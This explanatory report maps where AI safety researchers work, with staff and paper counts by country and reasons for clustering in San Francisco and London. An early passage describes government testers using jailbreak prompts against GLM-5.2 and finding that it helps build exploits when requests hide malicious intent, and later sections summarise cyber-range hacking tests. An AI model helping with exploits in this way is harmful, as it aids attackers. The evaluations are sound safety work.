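# Where AI safety researchers work: the concentration in the United States and Britain, and its consequences

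## What is AI safety work, and who builds the models it concerns?

AI safety is work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, through accident, misuse or loss of human control. These systems are mostly general-purpose models that can write, program, answer scientific questions and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks into malicious use (such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon), malfunctions (which include loss of control) and systemic risks (such as upheaval in the labour market). The definition above clearly covers the first two groups. Systemic risks are a borderline case, so a count of safety researchers depends partly on whether it includes people such as economists who study AI and jobs.

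AI safety work has two branches, technical research and governance. Technical safety researchers study the models themselves. Their main topics are alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside it), robustness (keeping its behaviour sound under attack or in unfamiliar conditions) and evaluation. Governance work consists of policy research, standards, law and diplomacy directed at AI risk.

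Typical work in the technical branch of AI safety includes running safety evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities, behaves badly or has weak safeguards. In the summer of 2026, staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.AI. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the staff downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and ran it on their own cloud servers. They reproduced two of the developer's published test results to check that they had set it up correctly. Then they gave it 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, first unaltered and then with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It never refused on ten other tasks that involved building working exploits (code that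 takes advantage of a software flaw) but showed no malicious intent. CAISI concluded that the safeguards do not fully prevent the model from helping with hacking when a request is not openly malicious.

Governance work involves more drafting and more meetings. One example is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments requested at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. A team of more than 30 writers produces early drafts for outside specialists to read. A consolidated draft then goes to a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, to senior scientific advisers, and to reviewers from industry and civil society. Chapter writers go through the comments and decide which ones call for a change. The writers have full discretion over the text, and they make no specific policy recommendations.

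The people who do this work are employed by AI companies, non-profits, universities and state institutes. All four appear in Bengio and colleagues' list of contributors. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI reviewed the draft. Writers came from universities including Oxford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) supplied part of the secretariat. AISI and CAISI are both AI safety institutes, meaning state-backed bodies that study or test advanced AI for risks, though neither has the word "safety" in its name. A dedicated safety organisation is a body, or a team within one, whose stated main purpose is AI safety. This includes an alignment team inside a large company but not the company's sales staff.

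### Frontier models, open weights and the companies behind them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time. Much safety work focuses on these models because new dangerous abilities tend to appear in them first.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. GLM-5, which Z.AI released in February 2026, has 744 billion of them. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access through an app or a programming interface. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can release the weights without publishing the training data or the training method.

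The difference matters for safety because users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it after release. One benefit of openness is that outsiders can study the model closely without the developer's help. CAISI, for example, did not need to use Z.AI's own service to test GLM-5.2.

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead the field as of late 2026. Chinese developers are some months behind and are strongest in open-weight models. *Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists seven leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu (now Z.AI). A current list would also include ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and the Shanghai start-up StepFun. The main European developer is Mistral, in Paris.

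| Country | Developer | Main model family |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic | Claude |
| United States | OpenAI | GPT |
| United States, with a large British arm | Google | Gemini |
| China | Alibaba | Qwen |
| China | ByteDance | Doubao |
| China | Tencent | Hunyuan |
| China | Baidu | Ernie |
| China | DeepSeek | DeepSeek |
| China | Moonshot | Kimi |
| China | Z.AI (Zhipu) | GLM |
| China | MiniMax | MiniMax |
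| China | StepFun | Step |
| France | Mistral | Mistral |

This report assigns each company on this list to the country where it is based, except for Google DeepMind, the part of Google that builds Gemini. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists Google DeepMind under both the United States and the United Kingdom. A non-Western frontier model is one whose developer is based outside North America, Europe and their close allies. At present, nearly all such models are Chinese.

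Chinese models and open-weight models are overlapping but distinct categories, though the overlap is large. Alibaba offered its Qwen3-Max model in 2025 only through a programming interface, while OpenAI and Mistral have both released open-weight models. It is also uncertain whether Chinese developers will keep releasing open-weight models. Company leaders at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Graylin and colleagues. However, the press reported the same month that the Chinese government was considering export restrictions on the country's most advanced models.

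### How far behind the Chinese models are

Researchers usually express the gap between American and Chinese models in months. They give both the same tests, find the American model whose results a Chinese model matches, and count the time between the two release dates. No single test covers everything, so CAISI compares models using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of passes and failures. On CAISI's scale, a model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a task, so if the lower model has an even chance, the higher one should succeed about ten times in eleven.

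On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. Estimates for 2026 fall in the lower half of that range. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. It found that GLM-5.2, released in mid-June, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall, six months after the OpenAI model came out in December. Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, but this comparison groups models by openness and reflects differences between countries only indirectly.

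The newest estimate, from AISI, covers only offensive hacking ability. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), posted on 8 December, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges (simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into). Claude Mythos 5 dates from June 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and opened its weights in November, so the lag was four or five months, depending on which date is used. Neither model completed the hardest range, and AISI judges that the gap has broadly held since July.

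Four to eight months is therefore a reasonable working figure for late 2026, though the low end is based largely on hacking tests. The comparison covers only models that companies have released, not those they keep for their own use.

Some reports give much smaller gaps. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. These figures need not contradict the estimates in months, because a percentage depends heavily on which test produced it, as CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 show. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%, which leaves little room for any model to score much higher. On a private test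 of rewriting programs in another language, the scores were 42% and 78%. CAISI's staff wrote that test and have not published it, so no developer could have trained a model on the answers. GLM-5.2 also scored well below Claude Opus 4.6 on the private test, although Z.AI had placed it between two newer Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, for coding.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, is a similar case. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in front-end coding, the building of what a user sees on a web page, in tests by the evaluator Arena. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported weaker results. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable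 American models, though it completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. On 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, it never reached the most serious kind of exploit, which the best models managed in about half the cases. Kimi K3 was therefore at the front in a commercially important skill but clearly behind in a dangerous one, which matters more for safety.

The gap may widen again in 2027. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in late November, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Z.AI's next flagship model had been delayed, possibly to the first quarter of 2027 or later. One cause was that American companies had got better at blocking distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Another was a US rule, in force since 19 November,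 that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to increase from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to those chips.

### Where the people are

Most of the small workforce that works full-time on AI safety is in the United States or the United Kingdom. Capable models are also built in other countries, and the strongest ones that anybody can download and modify come largely from China. Graylin and colleagues found that the leading developers there generally treat safety as a matter of complying with government rules.

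Remler argues that the most rigorous research has dealt "almost exclusively" with American developers and has left an "analytical vacuum" about Chinese ones. The claim is sweeping, and Remler writes as an analyst of threats to the United States. CAISI and AISI have tested several Chinese models in the months since. Still, such an imbalance could easily arise if researchers work in the same cities as the American companies and are sometimes employed by them.

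Where researchers work can differ from where they come from. Many AI researchers in the United States, for example, were born in China. A Chinese citizen who studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and now works on interpretability in San Francisco counts toward the American total by workplace and the Chinese total by nationality. A field concentrated in two countries by workplace can therefore be much more mixed by origin. Workplace largely determines which models researchers can examine before release, whose computers they use and which government's rules they work under. Nationality and upbringing affect other things, such as the languages they read, the colleagues they can call and the visas they need.

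The mix of researchers can also change even if the workplaces don't move. The Next Web, again drawing on Stanford's AI Index, reported an 89% drop in the migration of AI talent to the United States. That figure covers new arrivals in AI generally, not safety staff specifically, and doesn't show how many of the researchers already there will stay.

A country share is the percentage of a stated total (staff, organisations or papers) that a stated rule assigns to one country. For staff, the usual rule is workplace. However, a researcher in London may be employed by a company in California, and there is no standard way to handle such cases. Counting by workplace will give Britain more people than counting by the employer's headquarters. An academic may also spend only a third of the week on safety. Full-time equivalents (FTEs) account for this by counting one person's full working time as one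 FTE, so two half-time researchers make one.

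## How much of the workforce is in the United States and Britain?

The most detailed public list of AI safety staff implies that organisations in the United States and Britain employ 87% of the people in technical safety research. Including governance work lowers the share to 78%. Both figures are probably too high, because one person compiled the list, mostly from websites, and it includes very few Chinese groups. Reasonable corrections lower the technical figure to 70–80%. The two countries' share of research papers is much lower, about 25%, largely because the available paper counts cover a much broader field.

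### The list of organisations

The list comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). McAleese looked for organisations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. McAleese then estimated the number of full-time-equivalent staff at each organisation from its team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and describes each final number as an "intuitive guess".

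The guesses add up to about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety research and 500 in what McAleese calls non-technical work. The second group includes governance researchers and government staff, but also campaigners, forecasters and grant-makers.

McAleese has revised the totals since first posting them in September 2025. The original version listed 68 active technical organisations with 620 FTEs and 45 non-technical ones with 489. A reader noticed that Apart Research, which runs short research contests on AI safety, was listed twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese merged them into a single row with 30 FTEs. The corrected text gives 67 active technical organisations with 604 FTEs and 49 non-technical ones with 500. The technical table has 66 active rows, not 67, but their FTEs add up to 604.

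McAleese also estimated that since 2010 the number of technical organisations had grown by 24% a year and their staff by 21%, while non-technical organisations and staff had both grown by roughly 30% a year. The staff growth rates are probably too low, because the model uses each organisation's present size for every year since it started. It counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company was founded. McAleese agreed with a commenter that the model's figure for 2015, about 50 people in the whole technical field, was too high.

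Another way to measure growth is to compare the list with McAleese's previous estimate, from 2022, of 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs. By that measure, technical staff doubled in three years (26% a year) and non-technical staff grew fivefold (71% a year). Some of the increase comes from a more thorough search, so these figures overstate hiring.

The list is more than a year old, and there seems to be no newer one with the same detail. At 21% annual growth, the 604 technical FTEs in September 2025 would have become about 760 by December 2026.

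### Country shares

McAleese did not add up the staff by country, but the totals can be worked out from the table. This section counts all staff of each active technical organisation in the country of its headquarters, or of its university if it is an academic group, because the table does not show where individuals work. Google DeepMind is counted under Britain because its head office is in London. Five groups without a clear home country, of which Apart Research is by far the largest, are listed in a separate row.

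| Country | Active technical organisations | FTEs | Country share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 45 | 384 | 63.6% |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 143 | 23.7% |
| China | 1 | 10 | 1.7% |
| Canada, Czechia, Israel and Switzerland | 5 | 25 | 4.1% |
| No clear home country | 5 | 42 | 7.0% |
| Total | 66 | 604 | 100% |

The largest American employers on the list are Anthropic, with 40 FTEs; METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, with 31; and Goodfire, an interpretability company, with 29. The British total depends much more on a few employers, with AISI (50 FTEs) and Google DeepMind (30) making up more than half of it. The only Chinese entry is Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University. Of the 66 organisations on the list, 38 have five FTEs or fewer.

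Five small groups in the American row (Timaeus, PIBBSS, Aether, CaML and Contramont, with 22 FTEs between them) are hard to assign to one country. Without them, the American share would be 60%. If all the groups with no clear home country were American, it would be 71%.

By the same rule, the United States and Britain have 67% of non-technical staff, compared with 87% of technical staff. Of the 489 non-technical FTEs in McAleese's published table, 180 (37%) are American, 146 (30%) are British, 79 (16%) are in continental Europe, 35 (7%) are in China, and 49 (10%) belong to groups that are international or hard to place. Britain's share is much closer to the American share than it is in technical work. The largest employer is the European AI Office, the European Union body that oversees general-purpose models, with 50 FTEs. The table includes four Chinese organisations, compared with one in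 the technical table.

The British and American figures for non-technical work both include institutions that also work on other subjects. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge is listed with 25 FTEs, but a commenter who works there guessed that only about a quarter of its work was relevant. Counting only that quarter would lower the British share of non-technical staff from 30% to 27%.

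Adding the two tables gives 1,093 FTEs, of which 52% are American, 26% British and 4% Chinese.

### How far corrections move the technical shares

Google DeepMind has safety researchers in both London and California, so counting all 30 as British is somewhat arbitrary. If all of them counted as American, the British share would fall from 24% to 19% and the American share would rise to 69%. An even split would give Britain 21%. The combined share is 87% in every case. The rule also counts OpenAI's and Anthropic's London staff as American, which understates the British share.

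The British total is also uncertain because it includes David Krueger's group, which may no longer be in Britain. McAleese lists the group at Cambridge with 15 FTEs, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes Krueger as an assistant professor at the University of Montreal. If the whole group now counts as Canadian, Britain's share is 21% and the two countries' combined share is 85%.

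The missing Chinese groups matter much more. A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote that many were absent from the technical list, including some that explicitly call their work AI safety. Concordia AI, in Beijing, has identified 28 Chinese research groups in the field. Their staff numbers are uncertain, but if each has five FTEs, the total of 140 would replace the 10 already on the list and bring the world total to 734. China's share would then rise from under 2% to 19%, level with Britain's, and the American share would fall to 52%.

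This result depends heavily on the assumed size of a group. China would have 9% of the total if each group had two FTEs, and 27% if each had eight. Eight is about the average for the university groups on McAleese's list, but those groups are probably larger than typical, since well-known groups are easier to find.

Adding only Chinese university groups would also skew the count, because the list misses many Western academics for the same reasons. McAleese looked for organisations that focus on safety or contribute heavily to it. The list omits professors who split their time between alignment and ordinary machine learning, and those who work on safety full-time in departments that don't use the term. McAleese may also have undercounted staff at the groups on the list. The Berkeley commenter put that centre's technical staff at about 18 FTEs, where McAleese had 10.

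Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh shows how large the gap could be. It contributed to 646 articles related to AI safety between 2019 and 2024, more than any other institution, according to Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research output. But it has eight FTEs on McAleese's list, all in Professor Vincent Conitzer's group.

One way to treat the three countries alike is to assume that their university groups are distributed in the same proportions as their papers. ETO found about 175 American and 36 British articles for every 100 Chinese ones. At that ratio, 28 Chinese groups would imply 49 American and 10 British ones. McAleese's list has 13 American academic groups, excluding a student society at Harvard, and one British group. Adding the missing 36 American and nine British groups, again at five FTEs each, gives the United States 59%, Britain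 20% and China 15%. This adjustment is rough because ETO's articles cover a much wider field than McAleese's list, but it shows that correcting for academics in all three countries would undo part of the rise in China's share.

### Safety staff inside the AI companies

The company figures are also weak. McAleese put Anthropic at 40 technical FTEs, Google DeepMind at 30 and OpenAI at 15, and a commenter was surprised at how low the first two were. McAleese replied that the estimates came partly from the companies' research agendas and publications and covered only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability. Including staff who sometimes work on safety could raise the figures a lot. Someone else thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had already passed 40.

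Another commenter noticed that McAleese's figures for past years were higher in the 2025 version than in the 2022 version, and suggested that the present total might therefore also be 50% to 100% too low. McAleese attributed the rise to a longer list of organisations and the change in how the model treats an organisation's early years. Only the longer list is evidence of an undercount, so the commenter's range is probably too wide to rely on.

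The companies publish very little about the size of their safety teams. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, asked developers to name their technical safety teams and give the approximate number of FTEs in each. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. Z.AI reported more than ten FTEs in its Safety Center and described their work as immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks and building classifiers (programs that detect harmful requests or answers). Some of that work may fall outside the kind of research McAleese counted.

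Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) gave a higher estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, writing that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI have about 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. Roughly 200 of them are at OpenAI and two or three are at xAI.

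Olson's total is more than four times the 85 FTEs that McAleese counts at the same companies (McAleese's list excludes xAI). The gap is especially wide at OpenAI, where Olson counts about 200 and McAleese 15. Hiring between September 2025 and March 2026 can hardly explain that, so the two must be counting different jobs. A safety role at an AI company can mean alignment research, attacking a model to find its weak points, enforcing the rules on users, or working on policy. Mentat points out that Olson's column does not define the term.

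Using Olson's 373 in place of McAleese's 85 would raise the combined American and British share of technical staff from 87% to 91%. The split between the two countries is harder to estimate. OpenAI and xAI account for a little over 200 of the 373, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. Britain has 17% of the world total if 40 of those are at Google DeepMind, and 24% if 100 are.

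The table below sets the main versions of the technical count side by side.

| Version of the technical count | United States | United Kingdom | China | US and UK together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's corrected list | 64% | 24% | 2% | 87% |
| Google DeepMind counted as American | 69% | 19% | 2% | 87% |
| 28 Chinese groups of five FTEs included | 52% | 19% | 19% | 72% |
| The same, with matching American and British university groups | 59% | 20% | 15% | 78% |
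| 28 Chinese groups included, with Olson's company figures | unclear | unclear | 14% | 80% |

The last row is biased against China, because it uses a generous count for Western companies and leaves out safety staff at Chinese ones. Alibaba, for instance, has people working on safety in its Qwen team and a separate security team, according to the Future of Life Institute. The 80% figure is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

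### Counting papers

Papers are easier to count than people, and they usually list their authors' institutions. ETO trained a machine-learning model to find safety-related articles among hundreds of millions of academic works. An article counts for a country if at least one author works at an organisation there, so an article with authors in both the United States and Britain counts once for each. ETO defines top-cited articles as the most-cited 10% of those published each year.

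| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Share of all safety articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Share of top-cited safety articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 2% |

China is clearly second here, with more than half as many articles as the United States and much faster growth. About 14% of its articles are among the top-cited, the same proportion as for American articles and slightly more than for British ones (13%). But Chinese articles average 36 citations, compared with 48 for American ones. India's output has grown even faster than China's, but only 4% of its articles are among the top-cited.

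China's 12% is still low for a country that produces so much AI research. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) gives China 36% of all AI publications in 2025, the United States 12% and Britain 2.7%. The American share was higher in 2020, at 18%, so the United States' share of safety papers is probably only slightly higher than its share of AI papers generally. China's share of safety papers is far lower than its share of AI papers. The two sources use different data, but ETO also found within its own collection that Chinese authors were less common in safety research than in AI research as a whole.

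Estimates depend heavily on what counts as a safety paper. ETO uses what it calls a "very broad definition" and tries to include everything commonly linked to the safety or security of AI. The prominent topics in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* included algorithmic fairness, gender bias, explainable machine learning and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from). Much of this work has little to do with frontier models. The ten companies with the most safety articles include IBM and Robert Bosch, a German engineering firm, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI.

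*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a much narrower definition. A language model assigned each of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025 to a single class based on its title and abstract. The safety class covered work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Papers on discrimination and privacy went into a separate ethics class, and papers on the robustness of narrower systems into a third. Only 2,182 papers were classed as safety.

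ETO's percentages imply about 56,000 safety articles, more than 25 times as many as Silva counted. Some of the difference arises because Silva covered only ten conferences, but the definition of safety clearly matters too. The definition also affects how fast the field appears to be growing. Safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers in Silva's data, while ETO put it at about 2% of all AI research in both of its first two releases. ETO's country shares are therefore a poor guide to where researchers work on the risks from frontier models.

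### Why Britain has many staff but few papers

Britain has 24% of the technical staff on McAleese's list but only 4% of ETO's articles. Part of this gap comes from missing data. Some articles in ETO's collection lack information about where their authors work but still count towards the world total, which lowers every country's percentage. The shares of the ten leading countries add up to only 57%, even though articles with authors in several countries count more than once.

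Comparing Britain with the United States instead of the world avoids most of this problem. Britain has 21 safety articles and 37 technical FTEs for every 100 of each in the United States. These two ratios differ by less than a factor of two, while the percentages differ by a factor of six.

AISI and Google DeepMind can account for the rest. Without them, Britain would have 16 technical FTEs for every 100 American ones, slightly below the equivalent ratio for papers. Both have large safety teams for the number of academic articles they publish. AISI often sends its test results straight to developers or publishes them in reports that an academic index may miss. It has more FTEs than any other technical organisation on McAleese's list, but none of the ten institutions with the most safety articles is British.

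ETO's broad definition lowers Britain's share as well, because it counts work on explainability, fairness and robustness, which large computer science departments and engineering companies publish all over the world. Germany, which has no technical organisation in the country table above, has more safety articles than Britain under this definition. The Technical University of Munich alone contributed to 340.

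ETO's restriction to English has the opposite effect, because it leaves out articles published only in Chinese. Including them would increase China's share and make Britain's even smaller.

### The falling American share

ETO has released three sets of safety figures, each covering six years, and the American share appears to have almost halved across them. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* contains the second set.

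| Years covered | Total articles | American share | Chinese share | American share of top-cited | Chinese share of top-cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

This cannot be purely a trend in research. In the second release, which covers 2018 to 2023, 30% of 45,000 articles is about 13,500 with American authors. The third release, which covers 2019 to 2024, has 11,829. Safety research as a whole roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2023, and American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so 2024 should have had many more American articles than 2018. Replacing 2018 with 2024 should therefore have raised the American total, but it fell by more than 1,600.

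The data or the method must therefore have changed between releases. One plausible cause is that more articles lack a recorded affiliation. That would also help explain why China's share of top-cited articles fell from 20% to 16% and its overall share stayed at 12% while Chinese output more than quadrupled. Changes to ETO's collection or to the model that selects the articles could have had similar effects. ETO calls its figures fuzzy estimates and warned that a small change from the first release to the second might not mean anything.

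The growth figures in the latest release are better for judging the trend, since ETO calculated them for all countries from the same data. China's output grew by 365% and that of the United States by 66%, which suggests that the American lead is shrinking. How much of the fall from 40% to 21% is real cannot be determined from these figures.

### Comparison with research on AI bias

Research on bias in AI, which studies how automated systems treat people unfairly, is a useful comparison because it has a different history and largely different institutions. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 692 papers in this area and found that the first author worked in the United States in 48.7% of them. It also measured inequality between the 52 contributing countries using a Gini coefficient, which would be 0 if every country had produced the same number of first-authored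 papers and 1 if a single country had produced them all. The result was 0.78, which is very high.

Of the papers on bias that Shrestha and colleagues collected, 56% have at least one author in the United States, 11% in Britain and 9% in China. That is 20 British papers and 15 Chinese ones for every 100 American ones. ETO's safety data, counted the same way, show almost exactly the same ratio for Britain but 57 Chinese papers for every 100 American ones. This suggests that the American lead over China is much larger in bias research than in broadly defined safety research, though how Shrestha and colleagues built their collection may exaggerate the difference. They searched databases such as Scopus and IEEE Xplore, added papers from a leading American-run conference on fairness, and followed up citations, all of which could favour English-language work from well-connected groups.

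China's contribution also varies greatly by topic. Chinese institutions supplied the first author of 17% of the papers on bias in language models but only 1% of those on general fairness methods, where the American share was 58%. A country's share of a whole field can hide differences this large. The same is probably true of safety, but neither McAleese's list nor ETO's totals give separate figures for each country's work on alignment or interpretability.

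## Why did the work gather around San Francisco and London?

Safety researchers gathered around San Francisco mainly because the leading American AI companies are there, and outsiders can rarely study a model before its release. Funders, training programmes and shared offices grew up nearby, giving more researchers reasons to move there. London's cluster began in a similar way around DeepMind, but since 2023 the British government has also been a major employer of safety researchers.

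### Companies, computing power and access

Both regions had safety researchers before large language models existed. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces modern alignment research to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000. The institute later settled in Berkeley, across the bay from San Francisco. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was writing about the dangers of advanced AI at Oxford by 2003, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016.

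In the early 2010s, people concerned about AI safety began to join DeepMind in London, which offered them more resources, research time and prestige than a university could. OpenAI and Anthropic later set up in San Francisco.

The cost of computing then moved the work further into the companies. Less than ten years ago, a university could train a language model on a handful of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for AI. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 of them and hundreds of millions of dollars. The companies also kept their best models closed. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study state-of-the-art models. That is partly a misperception, since some company employees report little more access than academics have, but it still affects where people apply. Pay also affects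 their choice, as the average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI.

### Funders and shared offices

Researchers who didn't want to work at a company or a university set up non-profits, which relied on donors because American federal agencies had little interest in funding alignment research. Most of the money came from people linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. The best-known funder is Coefficient Giving in San Francisco, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It gave more than $205 million to work on advanced AI between January 2024 and late 2025, according to the publication Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient.

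A grantee can spend a grant anywhere, so a funder's location matters less than who its staff know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone familiar than to vet a stranger. Grant-makers presumably also find it easier to fund people they know.

METR, the Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, is an example of how these ties build up. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder had worked at OpenAI. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier AI companies, and it hired other staff from Coefficient and from Longview Philanthropy, a London grant adviser. Funders and researchers often work in the same few buildings in Berkeley, San Francisco and London, so a newcomer with a desk in one of them can meet likely employers and donors without arranging meetings.

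### One applicant's route through MATS

MATS, a fellowship that places early-career researchers with experienced mentors, has supported more than 500 people since late 2021. Its mentors have come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and AISI, among others. Applications rose about twentyfold in the three years to late 2025. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the figures for summer 2026.

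| Stage, summer 2026 | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors' review | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got an interview or work test | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or team | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026. If each is about the size of the summer cohort, the program has roughly 360 places a year.

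Suppose a machine-learning engineer lives in a country with no safety organisation and has so far worked on credit scoring. Applying to MATS gives the engineer no reason to move, since the process starts with a general application that takes an hour or two, followed by tests, reference checks and interviews.

The scoring is less neutral because it favours applicants whose experience is close to the mentors' work. In the largest track, which covers experimental research, research skills count for 50% of the score, technical ability for 35% and soft skills for 15%. MATS multiplies the research score by 1 for directly relevant experience, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.6 for distant experience. An applicant with 80 out of 100 on everything would score 80 with direct experience but only 64 with distant experience. Only 40% of those who passed the first screening in this track went on to the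 mentors. Nationality doesn't affect the score, but directly relevant experience is harder to get in a country where nobody offers it. The engineer might make up some of the difference with remote projects or by moving before applying.

If the engineer gets a place, they have strong reasons to move. MATS says its autumn 2026 programme ran for ten weeks, mainly in Berkeley and London, with the office depending on the mentor's preference. Fellows received housing, meals and travel, as well as $5,000 a month and a further $8,000 a month for computing. Fellows in the summer cohort could work remotely if their mentor agreed. Where mentors live therefore largely determines where new researchers train.

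MATS also helps fellows get a J-1, a temporary American visa for exchange visitors. A permanent job usually requires another visa and an employer willing to sponsor it, which favours companies and well-established non-profits over small new groups. Visa rules can also keep people out of the United States, in which case London may be the engineer's best alternative, since going home requires no visa but there is no safety organisation to join there.

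More than 80% of fellows then get an extension of six to 12 months, with a stipend of $7,680 a month. MATS reports that most of them work from its London or Berkeley office, although some can work remotely or from other cities. By the end, the engineer may have spent more than a year abroad, and most of the people who can recommend them for a job will be in those two cities.

Recommendations matter in the job search. MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 and got 123 replies, probably from the more successful and engaged alumni. When asked how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned better skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Participants could take the skills home, but connections and references are most useful with employers who know the mentor.

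MATS says about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. More than 200 of those who finished before 2025 were at employers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, AISI, RAND, Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research. All of these except RAND, a research organisation near Los Angeles, have their headquarters in the Bay Area or London. About 10% of alumni have co-founded an organisation or research team. That is the most obvious way for alumni from other countries to continue the work at home, but it would mean leaving most of the field's funders and potential recruits behind.

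MATS breaks its figures down by research track, not nationality, so it is unclear how many fellows follow this path.

### The British state as an employer

Most of these causes also apply to London on a smaller scale, but London has AISI as well. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, traces the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the speed of progress had surprised even them. He announced the institute that November at the Bletchley Park summit. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to reflect a focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

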